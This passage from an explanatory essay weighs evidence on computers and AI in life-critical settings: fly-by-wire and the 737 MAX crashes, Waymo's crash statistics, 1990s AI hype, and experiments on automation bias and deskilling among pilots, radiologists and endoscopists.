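In this kind of failure, the machine's answers get worse because the patients have changed, even though it never enters a wrong state, so Forester and Morrison's argument about discrete states does not apply. The closest parallel in the 1990 debate is Ewing's complaint about analogue circuits, which drift with temperature while every part still works.

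### Airliners

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The Airbus A320 introduced this system to ordinary airliners in 1988. In Boeing's annual *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*, the A320 family has had roughly one fatal crash that destroyed the aircraft per ten million departures, compared with about one per million for the earliest Boeing 737s, from the 1960s.

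Most of this improvement must have causes other than the computers, because the 737s that Boeing delivered from 1997, whose pilots still move the main control surfaces through cables and hydraulics, have a record about as good as the A320's. Engines became more reliable, airlines trained crews to challenge a captain's mistakes, forecasters learned to detect dangerous winds near airports, and investigators shared what they found.

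Some of the other causes were also computers. One compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and warns pilots when they are about to fly into a hillside. Computers also control the engines of the later 737s. So the comparison shows that aircraft with computerised flight controls can have a very good safety record, but not that the controls produced it. Airbus, however, uses its own accident statistics to credit fly-by-wire with a large fall in crashes from loss of control, because the computers block commands that would stall the aircraft.

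The record is hard to reconcile with a blanket ban on computers in life-critical use. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, by a fleet that relies on computers throughout.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main counterexample. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling, and it could do so repeatedly. In October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

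Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first crash. Among them, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond faster than they did, and had left MCAS out of their manuals. A repair shop had wrongly calibrated the replacement sensor, and the crew of the previous flight had the same problem but reported it incompletely. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS for the second crash, while American investigators thought the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew's actions. A US House committee blamed Boeing's management for concealing information and the Federal Aviation Administration for weak oversight. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts had estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if it was not modified, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

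MCAS did what its designers had specified, so formal verification would not have caught the problem. Boeing later made it compare two sensors and act only once each time they indicate a stall, and US regulators let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. The crashes bear out Forester and Morrison's fear that software would kill passengers, but Boeing kept the computer and made its design safer.

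### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis have the best public record of any learned system in life-critical use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo compares its crash count, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

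| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 |
| Any injury | about 180 | about 1,020 |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same counties and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because a federal study estimated that 32% of them go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments for underreporting.

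These figures come from Waymo itself. Its staff wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind the method, although outsiders can repeat the calculation from crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo also took part in a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which found about 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for recent cars driven by people.

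The comparison also has gaps that Waymo acknowledges. It does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. These gaps could shrink Waymo's advantage, but they would have to be very large to account for the difference between its 3 serious crashes and the 58 that human drivers would have had.

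Deaths are harder to assess because they are so rare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated how much driving would be needed. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Waymo reported in 2026 that it was covering over four million miles a week. At that pace it passed 275 million miles in early July and reached roughly 360 million by early December.

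But over those miles, at least two people died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona, both in 2025. In San Francisco a speeding car ran into stopped traffic, and in Tempe a motorcyclist hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's software does not seem to have caused either crash, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault. With two deaths, the same calculation requires about 580 million miles. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor comparison for driving on city streets. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%.

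The mileage also combines many versions of the software, so it is not a test of the current one.

A crash count leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses with their lights flashing. The Austin school district had counted about 20 such cases, some after Waymo had sent out a fix. NHTSA was already investigating, and it opened another inquiry in January 2026 after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

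Companies can leave facts out of incident reports. In October 2023 a driverless car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business.

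Waymo's record does not fully support either side of the 1990 argument. Forester and Morrison were right that nobody could have established this level of safety before use, since the evidence came from carrying passengers on public roads. But if society had followed their advice, that evidence would not exist and, by Waymo's figures, about 840 more crashes would have caused injuries.

### Had AI been oversold?

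Forester and Morrison's 1990 book has a chapter on AI and expert systems. Meyer (1990), in *Summary of Computer Ethics (book)*, reproduced its list of contents, which includes the question "is AI a proper goal?" and ends with "the limits of hype". *Conclusion*, part of a student project at Swarthmore College that drew on the 1994 edition, quotes their phrase "wall of pro-AI propaganda". It also credits them with observing that AI had produced more exaggerated claims than most other fields. The project's own examples include Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; a computer beat the champion thirty years after that deadline.

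Forester (1992), in *Megatrends or Megamistakes?*, asked why people weren't relaxing while "machines exhibiting 'artificial intelligence' do all the work". He cited a review of market forecasts for robots, AI and other products. The forecasts had exaggerated sales in almost every case, sometimes by a factor of hundreds, mainly because the forecasters got their information from inventors and vendors.

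This was a sound judgement for its time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described expert systems as only "mildly successful" in industry after the boom had ended. Most of the specialist firms collapsed or shrank, according to *The Brain Makers*, a 1994 review of a history of the business, but hundreds of ordinary companies kept using the techniques for jobs such as factory scheduling and finding faults in machines.

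Forester's skepticism was a much worse guide to the long run. In the same essay he declared home banking a flop and said that home shopping had "failed miserably". Both claims were true in 1992, but home banking and home shopping are now routine. Elon University's database of old predictions also preserves his suggestion that the world had plenty of information technology and perhaps needed "more intelligence technology" to make sense of what it had stored.

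By late 2026 AI systems fit that description. They summarise documents, write software, produce machine-checked proofs millions of lines long and drive taxis through several American cities, so the doubts about what AI could do have not lasted. But the warning about vendors still applies to how often AI fails. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in real hospitals than the company had reported. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the revised sepsis model, six months before Wong and colleagues published the first independent test of it at several health systems. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

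## Experiments on how people rely on automation

Hospitals and airlines usually keep a person in charge who can overrule the computer. This protects patients and passengers only if that person notices the computer's mistakes. In his 1992 essay, Forester complained that people put "too much faith" in supposedly infallible machines, but he did not test the claim.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had already explained why such a person might fail. She observed that automation leaves an operator to watch that the machine is working and to take over when it isn't. Even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and oscillates around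 the target. These skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a beginner when it fails.

According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), people monitor automated systems especially poorly when those systems are highly reliable.

### Missing what the aid misses

Psychologists divide automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it.

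*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right.

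Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it failed to announce 19% of events, three times the true figure. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

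Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the result as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits, although the students with the aid did better overall. They handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for the others. They gave about six fewer correct responses than the others on the twelve events where the aid failed, and about eleven more on the other 88.

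Students at a desktop computer are a poor substitute for airline crews, but professional pilots make the same errors. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember indications they would have expected to see but that had not appeared.

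### Doctors given wrong advice

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, calls their study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on a standard scale of suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

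| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

A smaller experiment gives a more hopeful result for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, reading each scan with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure stayed at 63%. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

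In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o if they wished. One group's recommendations were unaltered, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

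The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, including three where both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

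The trial was small and the patients were fictitious. It also had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors given flawed advice would have done better alone. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which affects how often doctors see a wrong answer, but the trial measured how they respond to one.

### Screening at the ordinary error rate

In all these experiments, researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. The best evidence on what happens at an AI system's ordinary error rate comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

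The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 women in the group without AI. The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

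The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. ecancer described this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that the AI method is not much worse on this measure, but does not establish whether it is better.

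The increase in cancers found at screening is much less likely to be due to chance, but its value to patients is harder to judge. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later, and others might never have caused harm. Following the women through later screening rounds should help show how many were of each kind.

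These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, who measured how radiologists respond to wrong advice. The Swedish researchers measured the net result for all the women. Their radiologists may have followed wrong markings just as readily, but if so, the benefits of correct markings and better sorting made up for it.

The flight experiment measured both the harm and the benefit of the aid. On average, the aid increased the students' correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 per event when it failed. At those rates, it would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about one event in five. It failed on 12 in 100, so it helped. If it had failed 30% of the time, as the suggestions in Dratsch's experiment did, it would have made the students worse overall, unless they had noticed and started checking it more.

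An average improvement can still leave some patients worse off. If an AI system is bad at recognising one kind of tumour, women with that tumour may do worse than they would have with two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues found that the AI method caught a larger share of cancers at all ages and breast densities. It also caught a larger share of invasive cancers, but not of those that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue. The trial used a single AI system and one type of mammography machine. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and Dratsch's results suggest that beginners would be more easily misled.

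### Do doctors lose their skill?

Bainbridge also predicted that people would lose skills they no longer used. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss at four Polish centres. Doctors there began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether AI was used.

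The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the change and the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the change, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the difference. The patients may also have differed between the two periods.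 Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences that weren't recorded.

The fall was also larger among the five women doctors, who found adenomas in 37.5% of patients beforehand and 22.4% afterwards, while the men went from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for roughly two thirds of the drop in adenoma cases found, and some of their decline could be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

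With the AI switched on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the rate before the centres had any AI. Perhaps the doctors' skill fell by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it over the same months.

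Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause, since the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate at the start.

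When researchers measured their unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if AI makes doctors less attentive while they have it and the effect wears off after they stop. But the Norwegian study also compared performance before and after AI use, and its less experienced doctors had over a year to improve with practice. Neither study lasted long enough, or reduced unaided work enough, to test Bainbridge's prediction about experts who spend years only monitoring automation.

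### People as a safeguard

The flight experiment shows why Leveson was right to object when officials counted on air traffic controllers to notice software errors. Students working alone missed 3% of the six critical events, while students whose aid failed to announce those events missed 41%. The person and the aid therefore do not fail independently, or the two rates would be similar. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did not fail independently either. A safety case that counts on human oversight needs to include a measurement of how many errors people catch while using the system.

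People can also overrule a machine that is right. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration* (epocrates, 2026), a synopsis of a medical journal article, raises the possibility that doctors' supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. As AI systems improve, the doctor will be wrong in a larger share of disagreements.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, mentions automation bias by name. It will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much.

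Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students on the same flight task to test whether awareness helps. Some students worked alone and others in pairs, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and another was told that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the group told only that they could check. Telling students that they must check produced no significant improvement, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or a second crew member.

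Teaching students about automation bias prevented about a third of commission errors but had no measurable effect on omission errors. The students who were taught about it still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions. Wrong advice also misled the doctors in Pakistan, who had much longer training.
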